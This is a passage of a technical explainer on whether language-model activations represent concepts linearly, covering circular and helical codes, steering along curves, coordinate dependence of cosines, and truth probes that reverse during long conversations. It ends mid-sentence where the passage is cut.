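If a model represents the days of the week on a circle, it can add days by rotating. With the days numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, day k is at an angle of 360° × k/7, which puts Saturday at 257.1°. Adding two days rotates this by two sevenths of a turn, or 102.9°, to 360°, which is Monday. On a line, 5 + 2 gives 7, and the model would need an extra step to convert 7 back to 0.

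In coordinates, Saturday is at (−0.22, −0.97), and rotating it by 102.9° means multiplying by a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.22 & -0.97 \\ 0.97 & -0.22 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.22 \\ -0.97 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding a single fixed vector cannot reproduce this rotation. The step from Saturday to Monday is (1.22, 0.97), but the step from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97), and the cosine between the two is −0.22. Adding the Saturday-to-Monday step to Monday gives (2.22, 0.97), which is closer in direction to Monday than to any other day. The method that turns "king" into "queen" therefore fails for "two days later", even when the days lie on a perfect circle.

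Engels and colleagues tested whether models compute with these circles, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2's activations contain a circle of days, but it got only 8 of the 49 day problems right, about what guessing would give, so finding a circle is not enough to show that a model can calculate with it.

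In the two larger models, the researchers trained a probe to find the circle at the token naming the starting day or month. They replaced the two circular coordinates with those of another day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month. The circular replacement usually worked better than replacing the five directions in which the activations varied most.

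They also moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, where ordinary prompts would not put it. The model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle. "Very early on Monday" landed on Sunday's side of Monday, and "very late on Monday" on Tuesday's side, so positions between the seven points also have a meaning. This counts against describing the days as seven separate directions that happen to share a plane.

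### A circle still lies in a linear subspace

A circle lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace, so these findings are compatible with activations being sums. Each concept contributes a vector as before, but the vector can now move within a small subspace that belongs to the concept. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write this as

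$$h = \sum_f \rho_f\, v_f$$

Here $\rho_f$ is how strongly concept f is present, and $v_f$ is a vector of length 1 whose direction within the subspace gives the concept's value. For a happy text about Tuesday, the sum would include the happiness vector and Tuesday's position in the plane for days. Replacing Tuesday with Friday would change only the position in that plane. If $v_f$ never changes, the formula reduces to one direction per concept.

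After a debate about an early version of the circles paper, Olah wrote a 2024 note, *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?*, which separated the question of whether features add from the question of how many dimensions each one has. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a linear subspace. Their revised hypothesis still describes an activation as a sum, in which some terms have several dimensions.

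The circles therefore refute "one dimension per concept" but not additivity. The experiments don't confirm additivity either, because they replace the rest of the activation with an average, which removes any other concepts that changing the day might have disturbed.

Yao and colleagues point out that any invertible linear change of coordinates turns planes into planes, just as it turns lines into lines. The claim that days occupy a plane is therefore as robust as the claim that happiness has a direction. The claim that days form a circle is less robust, because stretching one coordinate turns the circle into an ellipse.

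Circles do cause trouble for differences in means. Suppose we collect equally many texts about each day and average their activations. The seven positions cancel:

$$\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=0}^{6} \big(\cos(360° \times k/7),\ \sin(360° \times k/7)\big) = (0, 0)$$

The average of the seven days is the centre of the circle, because rotating the circle by a seventh of a turn only swaps the days around, which leaves their average in place, and the centre is the only point that the rotation doesn't move. With real data, the average is near the centre but not exactly on it. For example, if Friday appears twice as often as each other day, the average is one eighth of the way from the centre to Friday.

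The average can still help detect that a text mentions a day. In the GPT-2 data, the days also varied along a third direction, which reflected how strongly the concept was present, so the shape resembled a cone. Averaging over all seven days keeps the cone's axis but loses the position around it. The resulting vector would respond about equally to Monday and Thursday, and adding it to an activation would not shift it toward one day over the other.

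We can get a vector for Monday by subtracting the average activation over texts about all days from the average over Monday texts. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, the vectors for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine of 0.62, and those for Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90. A strongly negative cosine between two concept vectors can therefore mean that the concepts are distant values of the same variable.

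### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have both an order and repeating patterns, such as their last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. The activations of GPT-J varied roughly in proportion to the number along one direction, and also repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers added a period of 100 and modelled the activation for a number a as

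$$h_a \approx a\,c_0 + \sum_{T = 2, 5, 10, 100} \left[\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) c_T + \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) s_T\right]$$

where $c_0$ and all the $c_T$ and $s_T$ are fixed vectors. With one period, this is a helix, which goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line. With four, it combines four circles and a line. The circle for T = 10 puts 7, 17 and 27 at the same position, since they share a last digit. For T = 2, even numbers are at one point and odd numbers at the opposite one.

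To test whether the model uses this structure, the researchers gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activation at that number with the formula's prediction for the right number and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer.

| What replaced the activation | Rise in the right answer's score |
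|---|---|
| The real activation for the right number | 8.34 |
| Line and four circles | 7.21 |
| Four circles only | 6.83 |
| The nine directions of greatest variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in a with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it fits anything. But it is incomplete, since the nine directions of greatest variation did better than the helix on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

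Like the circle of days, the helix rules out the view that every concept has a single dimension, but activations can still be sums of vectors. The formula for the helix is a sum of fixed vectors. Adding the helices for a, b and the answer also describes the activation at the last token well, once the model has read the whole problem.

But adding the helices for a and b does not produce the helix for their sum. On the circle for last digits, 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. Adding their vectors gives a vector at 270°, halfway between 7 and 8. The answer, 15, ends in 5, which is at 180°. Adding the angles gives this position (252° + 288° = 540°, or one full turn and 180°). A vector sum can store both numbers, but the model needs a further non-linear computation to add them.

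In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer, and later layers convert it into token scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they could not isolate that step.

Lee and colleagues list a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B as another counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis, which says that every concept is a direction.

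### Why a representation might bend

Modell and colleagues show that in GPT-2, the years of the 20th century follow a curve that bends through several dimensions, even though years have no cycle and a straight line would seem to be enough. They suggest that curves let later layers extract more information from the activation with a linear operation.

If a model stores a variable z, with values 1, 2 and 3, as points on a line, a linear probe can separate high values from low ones but can't single out the middle value. If the model stores both z and z², the three points lie on a curve at (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). A linear probe can then single out the middle value using the score 4z − z² − 3.5, which is linear in the two stored numbers and equals 0.5 when z is 2 and −0.5 when z is 1 or 3.

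The theory starts with a continuous one-to-one match between a concept's values and points in the activation space, so the points are connected in the same way as the values. A range of values gives a curve, a cycle gives a loop, and separate values give separate points. Researchers call such a shape a representation manifold.

If one also assumes that the cosine between nearby points depends only on how far apart their values are, and falls as that distance grows, then lengths along the curve are proportional to distances between values. This holds however much the curve bends. But the cosine between distant points may be a poor measure of how far apart their values are, because the curve can turn back on itself.

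The years followed the curve in nearly perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues found a much better fit when they measured a year by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is GPT-2's release year. Distances along the curve then had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on this scale, where the gap between 1990 and 1999 is almost five times the gap between 1900 and 1909. They chose the scale after seeing that equal spacing failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

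The theory predicts least about concepts like dog and animal. Dogs, cats and horses are separate values with nothing obvious between them, so there is no reason to expect a smooth curve through them.

### Steering along a curve

If a concept's values lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through activations that the model rarely or never produces. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared following the straight line with following the curve in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then chose 50 points between one answer and another and replaced the model's activation with each point in turn.

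Along the curve, the model's answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. The researchers measured how far the model's output probabilities were from those it gives without steering, averaged over each route:

| Concept | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
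|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The geometry of a perfect circle accounts for much of the jumping. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, and only 29% of it lies in the sectors closest to Tuesday and Wednesday, compared with 67% of the arc. In those sectors, the vector from the centre is at most 0.36 times its usual length, so the signal for any particular day is weak.

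The measure favours the curve to some extent, because the curve passes through averages of ordinary activations. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also took a sequence of ordinary outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the fitted curve more closely than the straight line did. For days, the R² was 0.77 compared with 0.42.

Adding a vector may still change one day into another. The difference between the averages for Thursday and Monday is exactly the vector from one to the other, so the straight path ends at the same point as the curved one. The straight path fails in between, which matters when researchers vary the steering strength to control the effect gradually.

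Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found that straight-line steering had a side effect on a different property. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. The activations for means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, formed a curve.

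The researchers then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along the straight line, the predictions had a mean of about 500, as intended, but a standard deviation far above 100. Following the curve to the same mean kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

Linear probes could still tell nine means apart, with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve. The mean is therefore easy to read with a set of linear probes, even though no single direction tracks it over the whole range.

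### Do the mean and the spread add?

Sarfati and colleagues also tested additivity directly. If the mean μ and the standard deviation σ contribute separate vectors, the average activation for any combination should be

$$c(\mu, \sigma) \approx c(500, 100) + u(\mu) + v(\sigma)$$

They estimated u by changing only the mean and v by changing only the standard deviation. Both u and v could follow curves, so the test allowed for concepts with several dimensions. The predicted activations for new combinations still did not match the real ones.

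This is direct evidence against additivity for these two concepts, and allowing each of them its own subspace doesn't explain it away. But the formula for a normal distribution suggests that mean and standard deviation may be the wrong pair to add, at least in the last layer. There, as in the argument from next-token prediction, the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is a dot product with the final, normalised activation. If that activation were a sum of a part for the mean and a part for the standard deviation, raising the mean from 500 to 600 would change

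$$\ln \frac{P(600)}{P(500)}$$

by the same amount whatever the standard deviation. For a normal distribution, the change is 100²/σ², which is 1 when σ is 100 and 4 when σ is 50. No sum of that form can give the right predictions in both cases.

A different sum can. The log-probability of a number x is

$$\ln P(x) = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,x - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,x^2 + \text{constant}$$

so the model could add one vector scaled by μ/σ² and another scaled by 1/σ². As with black and white discs in Othello, two quantities that seem natural to people may fail to add while another description of the same information succeeds. Sarfati and colleagues did not test this pair, though they accept that other decompositions might work. Their result shows that a model need not add the concepts a researcher happens to name, but it doesn't rule out sums altogether.

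### Codes that use size instead of direction

A code can also be a sum of vectors without giving each concept its own direction or subspace. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found such a code in gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep all their memory in a single vector. The researchers trained the GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30.

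The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it appeared, and recorded its position by the size of the vector. Suppose that A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and the three positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence B, A, B is then

$$1 \times (0, 1) + 0.1 \times (1, 0) + 0.01 \times (0, 1) = (0.1,\ 1.01)$$

The larger entry shows that the first symbol is B. Subtracting (0, 1) leaves (0.1, 0.01), so the second symbol is A. Subtracting (0.1, 0) leaves (0, 0.01), so the third is B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network removes one layer at a time, using the symbol it has just produced.

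A linear probe cannot read the second symbol directly. The two entries always add up to 1.11, so the second entry adds no information to the first. The first entry is 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11 when the second symbol is A, and 0, 0.01, 1.00 or 1.01 when it is B, so no single cutoff separates the two groups.

The researchers tried to change symbols in the networks' memory in three ways and measured how often the output changed as intended:

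| Size of memory vector | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each pair of neighbours | Symbol vectors scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The larger networks used separate subspaces, as the linear view predicts. The smaller ones had little room for them, because nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations. The onion code needs only 30 directions.

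The onion code is consistent with addition, because its memory is still a sum of scaled vectors, but reading it linearly fails. Changing a vector's length moves its symbol to another position, which contradicts the idea that a longer vector means more of the same concept.

Csordás and colleagues found these codes in small recurrent networks, not in transformers. The codes suit a task in which the network retrieves symbols in a fixed order, whereas a language model may need any part of its activation at any time. The researchers suspect that transformers could learn similar codes, because large language models must fit many features into a comparatively small residual stream, but they did not test this.

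## The view that linearity holds only for a given model, layer, concept and dataset

The evidence so far for the linear representation hypothesis is mixed. Many concepts appear to have a direction, but days of the week lie on a circle, and the discs on an Othello board look linear or non-linear depending on how researchers label them. Some critics conclude that nobody can say whether the hypothesis is true, because its usual wording doesn't specify what would count as evidence against it. Victor Veitch, who has helped to develop its mathematics, recalls in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* that he soon gave up on deciding whether the hypothesis was true and tried to work out what it means.

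### All features or some features

Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are directions. In the strong version, all or the vast majority are.

If "direction" means a single dimension, the circle of days refutes the claim that all features are directions. No counterexample can refute the weak version, which covers only some features, because its defenders can reply that days of the week were never among the "some". Lee and colleagues describe this reply as redefining features after the fact. One clear success is enough to prove the weak version, but that version doesn't tell a researcher whether to expect a direction for "dog" in layer 15 of a particular model.

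Lee and colleagues state the strong version as a claim about all features, which is easier to refute than Smith's claim about the vast majority. Under Smith's wording, days, months and numbers could be rare exceptions. Testing that would require counting features, and it is unclear how to count them. Smith asks whether "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple concepts. Smith also gives the example of a model that represents coloured shapes by adding one of three colour vectors to one of three shape vectors. The model uses six vectors, but a sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary could learn nine, one for each combination.

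Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. One of his arguments is that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't store anywhere as a separate item. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a long search through possible continuations found that it led to a better result. Some variable records the decision, but the reasons may not have one. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong version wrong. He also conceded that the evidence he had in mind for the weak version showed little more than that networks represent *something* as a direction.

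### What a testable claim has to specify

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with claims about one feature at a time. Each claim has to name a model, a location in it (such as a layer and a token position), a feature f and a distribution D of texts. It also needs a way of scoring errors, $\text{loss}$, and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

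$$\text{average over texts } x \text{ from } D \text{ of } \ \text{loss}\big(W h(x) + b,\ f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where h(x) is the activation at the chosen location. For a feature with a few possible values, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average is the probe's error rate.

With a tolerance of 5%, the Othello model fails this test for "black, white or empty" and passes it for "mine, yours or empty". Each result applies to a single feature, so there is no need to decide whether "the board" is linear.

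The average has to be over new texts from D. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can separate almost any 4,097 activations into two groups, even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on the training texts is not evidence of linearity. Lee and colleagues also describe a check by Hewitt and Liang (2019), who use a control task to see how much of the probe's success comes from the probe's own ability to learn.

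The choice of texts can also change the concept itself. One study of gender compared words such as "king" and "queen", while another examined gender bias in sentences, including one about asking a nurse a question. Finding a direction for the first concept is not evidence of a direction for the second. Results for one model may also not hold for the next. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe stays the same while researchers study it.

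A second part of the definition concerns whether the model uses the information. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, both 1 for French texts and 0 for English ones, and later layers use only the first. A probe can identify French perfectly from the second coordinate, but changing that coordinate has no effect on the output. To show that the model uses the information, researchers must change the activation and check that the output changes as it would if the feature had a different value.

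Other researchers treat linearity as a statistical hypothesis. One study that Lee and colleagues cite randomly reassigned attributes such as age and occupation to activations and found that the real pairing was more linear than the shuffled ones. This rules out one alternative but doesn't show how close the activations are to being linear.

### Theory about the last layer, evidence from the middle

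The layer matters because the best theory and the best evidence concern different layers. The argument from next-token prediction covers only the last layer, but Lee and colleagues report that probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. For sentiment and for making text less toxic, both improve up to the middle layers and then get worse. In a 28-layer model, both worked best at layer 15 for a group of properties that included truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy.

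A proof about the last layer doesn't carry over to layer 15 because the layers in between compute non-linear functions. A model could represent a concept along a curve in the middle layers and along a straight line by the last layer, or the reverse. Lee and colleagues know of an explanation for why middle layers often give more useful activations than the last one, but not for why those activations should be more linear. They list this as an open problem.

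They add that studies have most often found non-linear representations in the last layer. This is weak evidence, since they cite only three studies. One of these is about number helices, which appear well before the last layer in GPT-J. Researchers also found the circles of days in middle layers.

### What a change of coordinates preserves

Even with all these choices fixed, the cosine between a probe and a concept vector depends on the coordinates in which a model stores its activations, as the earlier example of doubling one coordinate showed. Yao and colleagues give the general rule. If we replace every activation h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, a displacement v (a difference between two activations) becomes Av. A probe w must become $A^{-\top}w$, the transposed inverse of A times w, because only then does every activation keep its score:

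$$(A^{-\top}w) \cdot (Ah) = w \cdot h$$

For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and apply it to one sad story and one happy one:

| | Old coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Sad story | (1, 2) | (4, 3) |
| Happy story | (2, 2) | (6, 4) |
| Displacement from sad to happy | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
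| Probe for happiness | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Probe's scores for the two stories | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Cosine between displacement and probe | 1 | 0.32 |

The cosine changes because it depends on an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, but its result depends on the coordinates. If we instead convert the original rule to the new coordinates, the cosine is 1 again. We can't determine which rule to use from the stories or their scores.

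The same problem affects the cosine between two displacements. A formality vector of (0, 1) in the old coordinates is perpendicular to the happiness vector. In the new coordinates, the two vectors are (1, 1) and (2, 1), and their cosine is 0.95. The cosine between the vectors for "dog" and "animal" therefore depends on the choice of inner product.

Sums do not have this problem. The happiness and formality vectors add up to (1, 1) in the old coordinates and (3, 2) in the new ones, and A maps (1, 1) to (3, 2). Whether one vector is exactly the sum of two others therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates, although measuring how far the sum is from the vector requires a definition of length. The dot product of a probe and a displacement is the change in the probe's score when we add the displacement, and it is also the same in both systems (1 in this example).

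Some parts of a model allow more freedom to change coordinates than others. In attention, the dot product of one token's query vector and another token's key vector determines how much the first token draws on the second. In the basic design, multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by its transposed inverse leaves these dot products unchanged, so the model computes the same function even though the angles between its keys are different. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys based on their cosines. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two models that behave identically.

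This change to the queries and keys has no effect on the residual stream. RMS normalisation also ties the stream to the ordinary dot product, because it divides each vector by its ordinary length, which rotations preserve but a matrix like A does not. This partly justifies using ordinary cosines in the residual stream, although the learned factors then stretch the coordinates differently in each layer.

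One objection is that training produces a single set of parameters, so the angles in it are facts about the model people actually have. Yao and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone drawing a more general conclusion should show that the angles stay the same across training runs.

### How often the training data mentions a fact

Lee and colleagues list more than thirty papers that use the linear representation hypothesis to justify a method, but only one on when the hypothesis holds. That paper, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025), studies facts that connect a subject to an object, such as a country to its capital.

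For each of 24 relations, they tested whether a linear map leads from the subject's activation s, taken from a middle layer, to the final activation o from which the model predicts the object:

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

They estimated W from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s affect o. If W left every vector unchanged, the relation would be a fixed offset b, as in the word analogies. A general matrix can also rotate and stretch s, so a good fit doesn't mean the relation has a single direction.

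To check that the map describes what the model does, they used it to edit activations. For example, they changed the activation for Miles Davis so that the model would predict he played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits that work is the relation's causality score. They compared these scores with the number of times each subject and object occurred together in the training data of GPT-J and two OLMo models. For OLMo, they counted the pairs in about two trillion tokens of text.

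In the OLMo models, the causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together. The correlation was only 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 with that of the object. The average score exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together often enough:

| Model | Average number of joint occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
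| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

In OLMo, relations that reached the threshold early in training already had high scores at that point. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to tell.

A model can also answer questions about a relation correctly without representing the relation linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples, but the causality score for this relation was 44%. Each star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

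The correlation doesn't show that frequency causes linearity. Models also answer more accurately about frequent facts, and in the final model accuracy and causality differed by only 11 percentage points on average, so the two are hard to separate. An experiment that changed the frequencies in the training data could test the causal claim. Even then, a result about maps between subjects and objects wouldn't show whether the vector for "dog" contains the one for "animal".

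### Directions that reverse during a conversation

The distribution of texts includes whatever comes earlier in the same text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and trained a linear probe on the activation at the answer token to tell factual answers from false ones. They measured success with a margin, which is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the false one, summed over the questions. A negative margin means the probe tends to rank the false answers higher.

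With no earlier conversation, the probe separated the answers cleanly. The researchers then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it some exchanges with reversed answers. The margin became negative, even on basic science questions.

The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained new probes on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together. They then replayed two conversations as if the model had taken part in them. One was about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

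The new probes still worked on general science questions after both conversations, but the margin became negative for questions about each conversation's topic. The model's own answers also became less accurate on those topics:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
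| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Science-fiction stories, which were recognisable as fiction, had much less effect than conversations. Lampinen and colleagues also tested steering with a different direction, taken from just before the answer. Adding it normally made the model more likely to say yes, and it still did after the conversation about consciousness, but after the one about chakras it made the model less likely to say yes.

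An activation can still contain the information about what is true when the margin is negative. Suppose one coordinate, t, is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and another, p, is +1 for the answer the situation calls for and −1 otherwise. In ordinary conversations t and p are equal, so the probe 0.3t + 0.7p scores every true answer +1. On opposite day a true answer has t = 1 and p = −1, so the same probe scores it −0.4 and the false answer +0.4. The probe is then always wrong, even though t still separates true answers from false ones perfectly.

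*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns against this mistake and recommends training probes on honest and deceptive contexts together, then testing one fixed direction in all of them. Lampinen and colleagues did something similar by including opposite day, so confusion with that instruction can't fully explain their result. Their probe could still mix truth with what a character in a long conversation would claim, and they favour an explanation like this, in which the model plays a role. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker.

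They tested few conversations and concepts. They read the activations after the answer, so the probe results don't show whether those activations affect what the model says.

Some changes of context leave a direction unchanged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that moving from plain text to a chat format changed only the constant in a truth probe's score, so a new cutoff would be enough to correct it. By contrast, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a large effect from asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct. For questions that required recalling a fact, the new probe directions were almost perpendicular to those found without the instruction. The old probes did not transfer consistently to the new prompts, although they did better on arithmetic than on factual questions. The transfer result is more informative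 than the angle between directions because it doesn't depend on a choice of inner product.

### How a local regularity can be useful

People who work with concept vectors can accept most of this criticism and still defend their methods. Smith distinguishes looking for examples from giving guarantees. Someone who wants to know whether a model represents deception in a particular setting only needs a direction that works there, even if the model represents the days of the week on a circle.

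Researchers can also estimate in advance where a direction will work. Braun built steering vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from pairs of answers, one showing a behaviour and one not. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired answers pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (4, 3) and (4, −3) each have a cosine of 0.8 with their mean, (4, 0). If both were (4, 3), the cosine would be 1. Steering also worked better for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were further apart along the steering direction.

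More than one direction can steer the same behaviour. Braun tried seven kinds of prompt and, for the same behaviour, got vectors that pointed in different directions. The vectors worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed on the same behaviours. So the fact that a vector steers well doesn't show that its exact angle to another vector is meaningful.

The relationship between linearity and word frequency in one model can help predict word frequency in another model's training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate how often a word occurred in OLMo's training data from how linear the word's relations were and how confidently OLMo predicted it. They then applied it to GPT-J. For objects of relations, 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% using only the model's confidence and accuracy and 31% for always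 guessing the average. Some estimates were far off, such as 974,550 occurrences for the constellation Boötes, which actually occurred 2,817 times.

Some uses need more than local success. A monitor that relied on the factuality probe to catch false statements would have failed to catch those the model made in the chakras conversation. The plan Smith criticises, to make a model safe by listing all its directions and checking each one, would work only if something close to the strong version were true.

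## Why a subconcept's vector should resemble its parent's

If activations are sums of concept vectors, the vector for dog should contain the one for animal, since every text about a dog is also about an animal. Their similarity depends on how much the dog vector adds to the animal vector, and on which texts' activations researchers subtract to compute them.

### From a sum to a cosine

Let $a$ be the vector that a model adds to its activations when a text is about an animal, and $d$ the vector that it adds for dogs in particular. The activation for a dog text is then

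$$h = a + d + \text{everything else in the text}$$

Over many varied dog texts, "everything else" averages out to a fixed background. A varied contrast set without animals has about the same background, so subtracting its mean leaves v(dog) = a + d. Texts about all kinds of animals have $a$ in common, and each kind of animal adds a vector of its own. If these additions average to zero, v(animal) = a, and

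$$v(\text{dog}) = v(\text{animal}) + d$$

This equation predicts nothing by itself, because any two vectors differ by some rest. The dog vector also equals the sandwich vector plus a rest. The prediction comes from assuming that the rest is unrelated to the parent, which in thousands of dimensions means nearly perpendicular to it. If the rest is r times as long as the parent, Pythagoras's theorem makes the dog vector $\sqrt{1 + r^2}$ times as long as the parent, so

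$$\cos\big(v(\text{dog}),\, v(\text{animal})\big) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

| Length of the rest relative to the parent (r) | Cosine between subconcept and parent |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.32 |

Additivity does not determine r, so it allows a wide range of positive cosines. A cosine of 0.1 would require a rest ten times as long as the parent. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72, which corresponds to an r just below 1.

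The rest of the dog vector could also point partly against the animal vector. If these two parts are equally long and have a cosine of −0.5, the cosine between dog and animal is 0.5, down from 0.71 when the parts are perpendicular.

### What the contrast set removes

If a share s of the contrast texts is about other animals, their mean contains the vector $s\,a$, assuming again that the other animals' own additions average to zero. Subtracting that mean gives

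$$v(\text{dog}) = (1 - s)\,a + d$$

and the cosine with the animal vector becomes

$$\frac{1 - s}{\sqrt{(1 - s)^2 + r^2}}$$

| Share of contrast texts about animals (s) | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within each column, the model and the dog texts are the same, and only the contrast set changes. Suppose the average activation is (5, 5) for texts without animals, (8, 5) for texts about animals of all kinds and (8, 9) for dog texts. Subtracting (5, 5) gives a dog vector of (3, 4) and an animal vector of (3, 0), which have a cosine of 0.6. Subtracting the animal average from the dog average instead gives a dog vector of (0, 4), which is perpendicular to the animal vector.

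Comparing dogs with other animals gives a vector for what sets dogs apart, which may be what the researcher wants. But a cosine of zero between that vector and the animal vector is not evidence against additivity, because the subtraction would produce it in any additive model.

Some of the best-known concept vectors come from contrast sets of this kind. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean across all 171 emotions, which cancels whatever the emotions have in common. Scherbakov and colleagues compared each concept with its opposite, which cancels any parent that covers both sides, such as "a story about honesty". Neither set of vectors is suitable for testing whether a subconcept contains such a parent.

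### Siblings and longer chains

Dog and cat both contain the animal vector. If their own additions are perpendicular to each other and both r times as long as the parent, the cosine between the two siblings is

$$\frac{1}{1 + r^2}$$

which is the square of the cosine between either of them and the parent. For r = 1, it is 0.5. If half of the contrast texts are about animals, it falls to 0.2.

Additions that average to zero cannot all be perpendicular to each other. If K siblings are equally common and their additions are spread out evenly, any two additions have a cosine of −1/(K − 1). For a hundred kinds of animal, this is about −0.01, so the additions are nearly perpendicular. If there were only two kinds, their additions would point in opposite directions, and for r = 1 the siblings would have a cosine of 0 instead of 0.5.

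Hierarchies usually have more than two levels. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, write a concept's vector as the sum of the steps that lead to it from the top of the tree. For a corgi, this gives

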